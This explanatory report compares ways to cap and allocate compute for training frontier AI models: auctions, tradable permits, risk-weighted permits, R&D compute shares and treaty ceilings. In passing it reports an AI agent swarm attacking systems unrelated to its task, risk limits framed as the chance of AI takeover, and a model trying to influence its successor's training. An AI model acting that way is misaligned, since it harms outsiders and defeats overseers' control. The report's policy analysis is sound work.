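# Auctions and tradable permits for training frontier AI models

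## What is being rationed, and what ways are there to ration it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few other developers build such models with enormous amounts of compute, meaning both computing hardware and the work it does. Some researchers, campaigners and company heads want governments to limit how much compute goes into future models. Under such a limit, developers would want to do more training than the law allowed, and someone would have to decide how much each could do. Governments have faced similar decisions over radio frequencies and air pollution. Many auction radio frequencies, and several issue pollution permits that firms can buy and sell. Proposals for auctions or tradable permits in AI training would apply one or both of these methods to compute.

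### Training runs

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers or later improves them. For a language model, the first stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of text and the computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats across a huge body of text. Developers call the average error the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text.

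A raw model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one, now mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, models learn to write code and solve science problems at this stage. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference and is not part of training.

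The size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, compares a run's total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip at its full speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so 100,000 of them would complete 1.9 × 10^25.

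Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining compute alone, partly because fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) typically added only about 1% to the total. That count now misses a good deal of compute because developers have expanded reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reported that by early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding it so fast that, by the companies' own account, their hardware could sustain the pace for only another year or two.

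Developers want larger runs because spending more compute on more data and parameters lowers a model's loss in a regular pattern, which researchers describe with scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a larger model may have abilities nobody predicted, and gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring.

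### What a run costs

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, mostly because computation has become cheaper. The largest publicly known training run, by Epoch AI's count, is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers seldom publish these figures, so there may well be larger runs.

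Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

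Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for each other. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining, a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, and a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million. The run occupies about 52,000 chips for three months if utilisation is near the middle of that range. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the same amount of computation costs more.

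Few companies train frontier models, largely because developers spend so much before the final training run. Many more could raise the few hundred million dollars for the final run alone. R&D compute is all the compute used to make better models, including compute for small-scale experiments, artificial training data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending.

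Chips are the other constraint. Developers cannot simply use fewer chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods would overtake it. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If all of it worked on one job at the middling efficiency above, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. But the same hardware also has to run experiments and serve customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and it plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies.

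### Why limit training, and why not

A cap is a legal limit on a quantity over a stated period. It is stricter than a threshold like the one in the European Union's AI Act, above which a developer may still train but takes on extra duties.

The economic argument for a cap starts with harm to outsiders. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei 2026), discusses an incident in which a swarm of AI agents connected with OpenAI attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of that loss would fall on people who neither built the model nor bought anything from its developer, which makes it what economists call an externality. When a developer chooses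 the size of its next training run, it counts the chips, the salaries and the expected revenue, plus any share of the harm it would bear through lawsuits or lost customers. It has no commercial reason to count the rest of the harm, so it trains more than it would if it had to pay for all of it.

Competition makes restraint harder. Two developers may both prefer to go slowly and do more safety work, but if each would lose customers and investors by doing so alone, both go fast, and an unenforceable promise changes little. Anthropic's conduct fits this pattern. Amodei argues for a slower pace, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, concludes that apart from admitting outside evaluators, it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race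 for market share is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and observes that Amodei's company is currently winning. A limit that freezes everyone in place does favor whoever is ahead, so how a government would distribute the permits deserves close scrutiny, but the argument from externalities still holds.

The first argument against a cap is that society would lose the benefits of the models it prevents. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in 5–10 years. If that is even partly right, training also has large benefits that developers cannot charge for, so externalities are a reason to encourage training as well as to limit it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable but called for legislation to slow the pace.

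Estimates of the danger are also weak. The botnet scenario is one executive's judgement. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, concede that the risk from models trained on any given amount of compute is highly uncertain, since some large models may be harmless and some small ones dangerous. If a harmless model is wrongly treated as dangerous, a threshold makes its developer do some needless testing and paperwork, whereas a cap can deprive the public of a useful model.

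A limit could also cause leakage, meaning that training moves to places where the limit does not apply. Amodei particularly fears that authoritarian states would build the most powerful systems first. The distribution of hardware is somewhat reassuring, since the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But Epoch AI estimates world capacity at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so a 10% share would be about 2 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 52,000 for three months. If frontier models do need no more than that, a shortage of chips will not by itself keep other countries from training them.

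These objections are strongest against a halt or a very tight cap. A looser cap gives up less but also delays development less. Amodei's point about earlier calls for a pause, that delay is worthwhile only if developers use it to make models safer, applies to a cap at any level.

### Six ways to hand out a limited right

Whatever the level, a government that sets a cap needs a rule for dividing it. A permit is a right to use a stated amount of the capped quantity. Governments have shared out scarce rights of many kinds, mostly by one of six methods:

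- First come, first served: under an American law of 1872, a prospector who finds minerals on open federal land and stakes the first claim may mine there.
- Official selection: for decades the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held hearings to decide which applicant most deserved a broadcasting licence.
- Lottery: in the 1980s the FCC drew lots for many of the first mobile-phone licences.
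- Grandfathering, or free permits for existing firms in proportion to past use: American power plants received most of their sulphur dioxide permits in the 1990s according to the fuel they had burned in the 1980s.
- Auction: Singapore takes bids for the certificates that anyone registering a new car must hold.
- Tradable permits: New Zealand's fishing companies buy and sell shares of each year's permitted catch.

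Allocating training permits first come, first served would reward haste, even though the scheme is meant to slow a race. Official selection lets a regulator weigh safety records, but firms know far more about their models than the regulator does, and every applicant has reason to lobby. A lottery is quick and hard to rig, but it allocates permits without regard to how winners will use them and attracts people who want one only to resell it.

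Suppose a government had grandfathered permits to the five big developers in proportion to Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI would have received 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 10%. A newcomer would have received nothing. The estimates are rough (DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents) and include inference, so a real scheme would need audited numbers. It would also need a base date already in the past, because a firm that expects its future share to depend on this year's use has a reason to use more this year.

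Auctions and trade leave more of the decision to prices. People often speak of them as rivals, but they answer separate questions. An auction is a way to choose the first holder of a permit. Trade concerns what the holder may do with it afterwards. A government can have either without the other, and all four combinations exist:

| | Holder may resell | Holder may not resell |
|---|---|---|
| Government auctions the right | European Union emissions permits sold at auction | Singapore's certificates for ordinary cars |
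| Government gives the right away | American sulphur dioxide permits | British clothing coupons in the Second World War |

Say a law allows ten training runs of a certain size each year, and developers are willing to pay $200 million for the right to each. If the government auctions the permits, it collects $2 billion. If it gives them away, the recipients get an asset worth $2 billion instead. In either case, if resale is banned, a developer whose project collapses leaves its permit unused while another that would have paid for it goes without. If resale is allowed, the first developer can sell its permit, and even a firm that got one free gives up $200 million by using it instead of selling it.

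### Scarcity in nature and scarcity by law

Radio licences and emissions permits are the usual models for such schemes, but they deal with different kinds of scarcity. If two stations transmit on the same frequency in the same place at the same time, listeners may hear neither. That would be so if no government existed. A licence says who may transmit, and so divides something that physics had already made scarce. (Only up to a point: regulators decide how wide a channel is and how much power a station may use, and better equipment lets more users share a band.)

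Nothing comparable stops a power station from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The harm from that tonne comes later and is spread over everyone. Emissions permits are scarce because a law fixes their number.

A training permit would be of this second kind, since one developer's run does not interfere with another's. Chips are scarce, but the market already rations them by price, and a developer who can pay for them needs no further permission to train. A permit would have value only if the law allowed less training than developers would otherwise do. Even a generous cap could soon reach that point. If the number of large runs held steady and their size kept doubling every 5.2 months, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020, a cap at twice today's total would begin to bind in under half a year. Better algorithms, however, would allow steadily more capable models under a cap fixed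 in FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that algorithmic improvements are worth a doubling of the training budget about every nine months.

Someone therefore has to set the cap before there are permits to auction or trade, and then keep revising it. Bidding cannot determine what the cap should be, because the price of permits would reflect how much developers want to train but not how much harm their models might do to other people.

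## What limits on training compute have been proposed?

### The law in December 2026

The European Union, California and New York have compute thresholds in law, but none of them caps the amount of compute used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

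California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same compute threshold and similar requirements.

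Congress has not yet passed an equivalent. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July 2026, would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, whose threshold of 10^25 FLOP is disputed in Washington. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected in October that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. In November he added that the threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that large companies can more easily afford to comply than small ones, according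 to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

The factor of 100 looks too high, since Grok 4's training run used only about 50 times the threshold and most of this year's Claude models used less than ten times. Sacks's claim about smaller firms seems stronger, because at Denain and Wu's prices a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $12–56 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too lax. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to revise the draft.

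### Treaty ceilings on a single run

Some proposals for international treaties would ban large training runs outright. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing such treaties and finds that four specify numbers. The strictest of the four is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other three, also from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

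| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Oversight of runs from | Ban on processing speed above | Oversight of hardware from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
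| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

Miotti and colleagues propose oversight through licences, as does Aguirre. Scher and colleagues would have an international body approve a run in advance and monitor it. They would also require anyone with more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

The speed limits may matter more than the accompanying ceilings on total training compute. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, so 10^19 FLOP per second is the peak output of roughly 10,000 chips. If that limit applied to a training run, the developer would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, even at full utilisation. Since runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, developers would stop far short of the ceiling. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, but at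 25% utilisation a run of 10^27 FLOP would still take about 15 months.

The bans differ by a factor of 1,000, largely because one is set above existing models and the other below some of them. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is twice the size of Grok 4's run, so no publicly known model would have exceeded it. It would stop developers from going much further by scale alone. A ceiling of 10^24 would have prevented existing models such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would let people keep using such models but not train new ones at that scale.

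Scher and colleagues set their ceiling so low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think a ceiling set too high could lead to human extinction. They also expect that by the time a treaty takes effect, better algorithms and data will let a run of any given size produce a more capable model. If algorithmic improvements keep being worth a doubling of compute every nine months, they will add up to a thousandfold gain in about seven and a half years, so by mid-2034 a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce roughly what 10^27 produces now. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, so they would also ban research on better algorithms.

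A low ceiling has drawbacks that a high one avoids. Scher and colleagues accept that theirs would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead. A low ceiling would also be harder to enforce, because it depends far more on finding small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more and may miss smaller ones. At 25% utilisation, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven weeks, whereas one of 10,000 would need almost 13 years to reach 10^27.

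### Limits on a developer's R&D compute

A compute limit on each training run doesn't restrict most of a developer's research, including the experiments that find better algorithms. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if a government delays training runs while this research continues, unused improvements accumulate. Other countries may steal them before the government approves a run, and progress jumps once it does. Several proposals therefore limit total R&D compute.

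*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes some options for the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. Companies could not train new models during the pause, but they could generate training data beforehand, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

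A milder rule would reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for work on more capable models. At OpenAI, where R&D takes about half the compute, this could cut the compute for capabilities research by up to a factor of ten. To keep companies from getting around the rule, the AI Futures Project would bar them from training on customers' data or buying data generated by outside AI systems.

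Safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, and the same experiment often serves both, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the 25% of compute set aside for safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But a company that has to publish its experiments may keep its best methods out of them, which would make the safety work less relevant to its products. The group suggests starting at about 5% and raising the share only if the research proves useful.

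Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether customers should be protected in this way. In Gan's economic model, a developer divides its compute between customers, capabilities research and safety research, and a regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 75% at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. This is some evidence against reserving 70% for customers. However, the model limits in advance how long any capability may be delayed, so it provides little evidence about a long slowdown.

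In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published by the AI Futures Project in November 2026, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a simpler plan in which companies publish audited figures on how they use their compute and reduce the share that goes to capabilities research. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, plus 2% that serves customers but also feeds back into training. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year.

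A simplified model shows how a smaller share of compute turns into a delay. Treat all of a developer's training as one continuous run. Let E be the effective compute that has gone into it so far, with each FLOP weighted by the quality of the algorithms at the time. Let T be the raw compute the developer spends on training each year, and S the efficiency of its current algorithms. The rate of progress is then:

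growth rate of E = T × S ÷ E

The algorithms themselves improve through research:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

Here R is research effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Research effort is proportional to experiment compute raised to a power λ, which is below 1 because a developer with fewer chips drops its least promising experiments first. If a cap cuts compute for both training and experiments by a factor k, progress at first slows by the same factor. It then recovers somewhat, because the developer goes on finding better algorithms, and settles at a pace slower than before by a factor of:

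N = k^((λ + β) ÷ (1 + β))

A cut from 66% to 15% makes k equal to 4.4. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, values chosen only for illustration, N is about 3, so progress that would have taken six months takes eighteen, a delay of one year. If ideas hardly get harder to find, N is only about 2 and the delay is about six months. The delay also depends on how long the progress would have taken without a cap. When N is 3, an intelligence explosion that would have lasted three months lasts only six months longer. The one-year estimate is therefore rough at best.

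The model assumes that the company's total compute stays constant, which is unlikely. When a company doubles its chips, 15% of them can do twice as much research. A limit on the share of compute therefore does not fix the total amount of capabilities research, and a market in permits would need that total to be fixed. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over. They would use the year to set up something more durable, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, an international agreement that includes tradable permits.

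A government could also restrict which models do the research. The August options include a rule that only models at least nine months old may help develop new ones. This rule would have little effect while AI systems contribute little to research but a large effect if they begin to improve very quickly, so people who doubt an intelligence explosion will happen have less reason to oppose it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on research compute as about as good as such a delay or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, since the cap slows progress immediately and the delay has more effect later.

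Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes capping each company's yearly R&D compute at a fixed amount rather than a share. Below the cap, a tax would rise with the amount used. With invented figures, a company might pay nothing on its first 10^26 FLOP, a 20% surcharge on the next 10^26, and a 100% surcharge on the last 10^26 before a cap of 3 × 10^26. The tax would lead it to give up its least valuable experiments first. A separate ceiling on single runs would stop it from putting its whole allowance into one model. Large runs are also harder to disguise as serving customers.

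Calero combines a cap with a tax because each suits a different kind of harm. A cap suits a danger that may appear suddenly at some level of capability, because it limits the amount of compute no matter how much companies are willing to pay. Harms that grow gradually, such as social disruption, are better suited to a tax, though it restrains companies less as AI becomes more profitable. Calero rejects cap-and-trade as less suitable because a FLOP of frontier research may do more harm than a FLOP at a start-up, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

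The scheme has gaps, most of which Calero acknowledges. Companies could split into several legal entities to get several allowances, so the regulator would have to count related firms together. Equal caps for every company would also hold back only the leaders, letting their competitors catch up. That may be good for competition, but it would leave more companies close to the capability the cap was supposed to delay.

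### Limits on assessed risk

Compute is only a rough indicator of danger, and some proposals would limit the danger directly. Calero would let a company use more R&D compute if it has an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The AI Futures Project would replace compute limits with a limit on assessed risk once the institutions are ready. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

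The group's example limit is a 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per company per month. The group supposes that the most dangerous stage of development would last 1.5 years at full speed and carry a 75% chance of such a takeover, which regulation could reduce to around 40%. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month for 17 months, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40%. But if regulation stretches the stage to 30 months, the combined risk rises to about 60%. A monthly limit would therefore have to become stricter as the slowdown lengthened, or come with a limit on the total risk.

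The advantage over a compute cap is that companies could earn the right to go faster by working more safely. If a company found a model trying to influence the training of its successor, it could withdraw the model, add monitoring or switch to a slower and more transparent method, and the assessors would lower their estimate. A fixed share of compute gives no credit for these steps. The AI Futures Project calculates that a fixed share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, although the time is worth most later, when the risk is higher and the models can help with safety research.

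A limit on the chance of a takeover is difficult to apply because someone has to estimate that chance. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and it warns that a hostile government could punish a company it disliked through assessments that nobody could prove biased. Two honest experts can disagree tenfold about the chance of a takeover, whereas compliance with a compute allowance is a yes-or-no fact. Until assessors have some record of accuracy, a limit of 1% a month would mostly enforce their opinions. Calero's arrangement is safer in this respect because a mistaken assessment changes the size of a cap but doesn't remove it.

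### The politics of slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were asking it to prepare for a slowdown, and someone could sign the letter without favouring any particular cap. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September.

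In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) observes that nobody has agreed what pacing AI development means in practice, so opponents attack measures that supporters do not want, and supporters promise benefits that would not materialise. Leicht still expects governments to try pacing soon, as progress or accidents alarm them, and fears that they will adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready.

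The usual objection to such limits is that China would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would do so about six months into an American pause, and conclude that a halt has to be global. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4–8 months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers the lead in months less important than the American advantage in AI compute, which is about nine to one. Chips can't be copied the way algorithms can, so that advantage could outlast a slowdown if export controls hold. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, the year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain from a 15% cap could use up most of the time the United States has to spare.

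## Who has proposed selling or trading the permits?

Three proposals published in 2026 would create permits that companies can trade, but only one would cap training. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a short World Economic Forum article from February, would cap compute for high-stakes training runs. *AI 2040*, which sets out the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would cap the production of chips and robots. Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap the power that companies use for inference.

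| | Christoph | AI Futures Project | Bornstein and Bedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cap covers | Compute for high-stakes training runs, weighted by risk | New AI chips and robots | Power used for inference |
| Who gets permits first | Developers, at least partly by auction | The highest bidders | Large users of compute, free of charge |
| Who gets the money | Countries that lack the means to audit AI | In the United States, mostly the adult population | Companies with permits to spare |
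| Main aim | Safer development | A slower transition to superintelligence | Lower energy use and more competition |

### Permits weighted by risk

In Christoph's scheme, a regulator decides which training runs count as high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It then caps the total compute for such runs over some period, and developers obtain permits in units of compute. The number a run needs depends on independent evaluators, who judge the developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse and turn their judgement into a multiplier:

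permits needed = compute × risk multiplier

Christoph gives no values for the multiplier, so suppose it is 0.8 for a careful developer and 1.5 for a careless one. For a run of 100 units, the careful developer needs 80 permits and the careless one needs 150. If permits trade at $1 million each, the careless developer would gain from spending up to $70 million on safeguards that lowered its multiplier to 0.8.

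This partly answers Calero's objection that cap-and-trade treats every FLOP as equally harmful, but the cap no longer fixes the amount of compute. If the regulator issues 1,000 permits, developers can use 1,250 units when all of them score 0.8, but only about 667 when all of them score 1.5. That is an advantage if the scores track real risk. But if evaluators simply become more generous, developers can use more compute without any public decision to raise the cap.

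Evaluators would also have to produce a score before there is a model to test. If the multiplier depends on the finished model, a developer won't know how many permits it needs until it has used the compute. If the multiplier depends on the developer's plans and earlier models, it may not reflect a danger that first appears in the new one. Christoph doesn't say which basis to use. A regulator could perhaps set a provisional multiplier and settle the difference after the run, as tax authorities do with estimated income.

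Christoph compares the scheme to banking rules that make a bank hold more capital against riskier assets. Under those rules, regulators let many large banks estimate risk with their own models, and the estimates often came out low. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, agreed that a bank using its own models may not report total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Lenient scoring could also weaken Christoph's scheme. The evaluators would be independent, which should help, but developers would have millions of dollars at stake in each score. A minimum multiplier would at least limit the damage.

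The regulator would enforce the rules with random audits and escalating penalties. Christoph says the goal is to make compliance cheaper than evasion, which requires large fines if audits are rare. If auditors catch one evader in five, a developer that avoids buying $150 million of permits gains on average unless the fine exceeds $750 million.

Christoph would use the auction revenue to pay for audits, model evaluations and safety work in countries that can't afford them. Christoph doesn't say which government would hold the auction. Most frontier developers are American, so Congress might well have to agree to send the money abroad. The proposal also leaves open how large the cap should be, how long each period should last and whether developers could bank permits.

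The article acknowledges that developers might split a large job into pieces that fall below the threshold, and that governments might use the monitoring system to spy on private research. Christoph still concludes that imperfect pricing is better than none. This is not always true, because a multiplier that rewards ineffective safeguards would let developers train more without making anyone safer.

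### Permits for chips and robots

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a fictional scenario built around a policy recommendation. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans in every way. They delay it until 2040; the AI Futures Project supposes it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario is not a forecast of what governments will do. Its authors put the chance of something like Plan A at only 5–20%, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

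The agreement relies on control of hardware. In *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and keep both in data centres that each side can audit. The essay describes controlling new supply as the easy part, because only a few companies can design AI chips.

In the story, permits are introduced once AI systems run much of industry, which is expanding very quickly. The countries confine this industry to special economic zones and let production of compute and robots grow at most fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 250 times the world's AI computing capacity today. The government sells permits to the highest bidders, who can freely resell them, and a robot permit costs around $200,000.

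Most of the revenue goes to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. It starts at $45,000 a person in 2032, as Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* reports, and reaches $1 million by 2035. By 2040 it is $10 million a year, according to the notes for *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast episode with two of the scenario's authors.

The figures for 2032 are at least consistent with each other. If companies bought 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each in one year, they would pay $16 trillion, more than half of what the American economy produced in 2025. That would cover a payment of $45,000 to each of roughly 270 million adults, which would cost about $12 trillion. But the revenue depends on the scenario's extraordinary economic growth, around 85% a year in 2032–33. If industry could not quadruple its production of robots and chips in a year even without the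 permit limits, there would be little revenue to distribute.

Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, considers the growth assumptions too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work with much slower growth. That is probably true of the agreement on AI research but less clear for the dividend, which has a political as well as an economic purpose. According to Mowshowitz, the AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to a complete shutdown partly because a deal is more likely to last if people keep benefiting from it.

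A robot permit looks cheap at $200,000 in an economy growing that fast. Suppose a robot works three shifts a day and replaces three workers who each cost $50,000 a year. It saves its owner $150,000 a year before running costs, enough to cover the permit in 16 months. Companies would bid the price well above $200,000 unless they expected wages to collapse or better robots to arrive soon. Both are possible in this scenario, so $200,000 could be too low or too high.

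The effect on chip prices is also uncertain. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another essay on Astral Codex Ten, guesses that Plan A's chip rules might make AI chips a few percent more expensive, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. That may be a fair guess for the cost of registering and inspecting chips, but a cap set well below demand would add more, because buyers would bid up the permits until demand fell to the cap.

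A company needs one of these permits to add a chip, but may then use the chip either to train models or to serve customers. At the middling efficiency assumed earlier, 5 billion H100-equivalents could perform about 10^31 FLOP in three months, some 20,000 times as much as Grok 4's training run. Even 1% of them could complete a run 200 times as large as Grok 4's. Plan A therefore restrains training by other means. Companies publish their research so that governments can monitor them and enforce limits, and in the mid-2030s development pauses at AI that outperforms top human experts. The hardware cap slows the economic upheaval and, by limiting robots, makes it harder for a country to rebuild its chip factories quickly if the deal collapses.

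China and the United States might never agree to such a deal. Mowshowitz cites two commentators who think China might accept equality in AI but would refuse an agreement that locks in an American lead, while the United States would insist on one. Mowshowitz agrees that acceptable terms will be hard to find, but says many deals look impossible until a crisis makes them urgent. The robot cap adds another dispute, because an equal allowance per person would shrink China's lead in robots and an allowance based on existing numbers would preserve it.

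### A tax by another name?

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare Plan A's permits with other ways to share the gains from AI. They conclude that selling permits and distributing the revenue is equivalent to taxing capital, in this case chips and robots, and using the tax to fund a basic income. Leaving out other taxes and foreign ownership, a person's income in their model is:

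income = (1 − t) × income from capital + wages + income from AI software + dividend

Here t is the share of capital income that the government takes, whether through a tax or the price of permits. Everyone receives the same dividend, while most capital income goes to a few owners, so a higher t narrows the income gap but leaves capital ownership as concentrated as before. Growiec and colleagues rate universal basic capital more highly because it would also spread ownership, by giving everyone a stake in the hardware or the companies.

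The policy has more effect as AI replaces human work. If AI can do every essential task, software is abundant and the supply of machines limits production, so nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of machines. Inequality, which the model measures by the variance of incomes relative to their average, is then proportional to (1 − t)², where t is the share of capital income taken by the charge. Taking half of all capital income would cut inequality to a quarter. A tax on AI software would have hardly any effect by then, because software would earn very little of total income.

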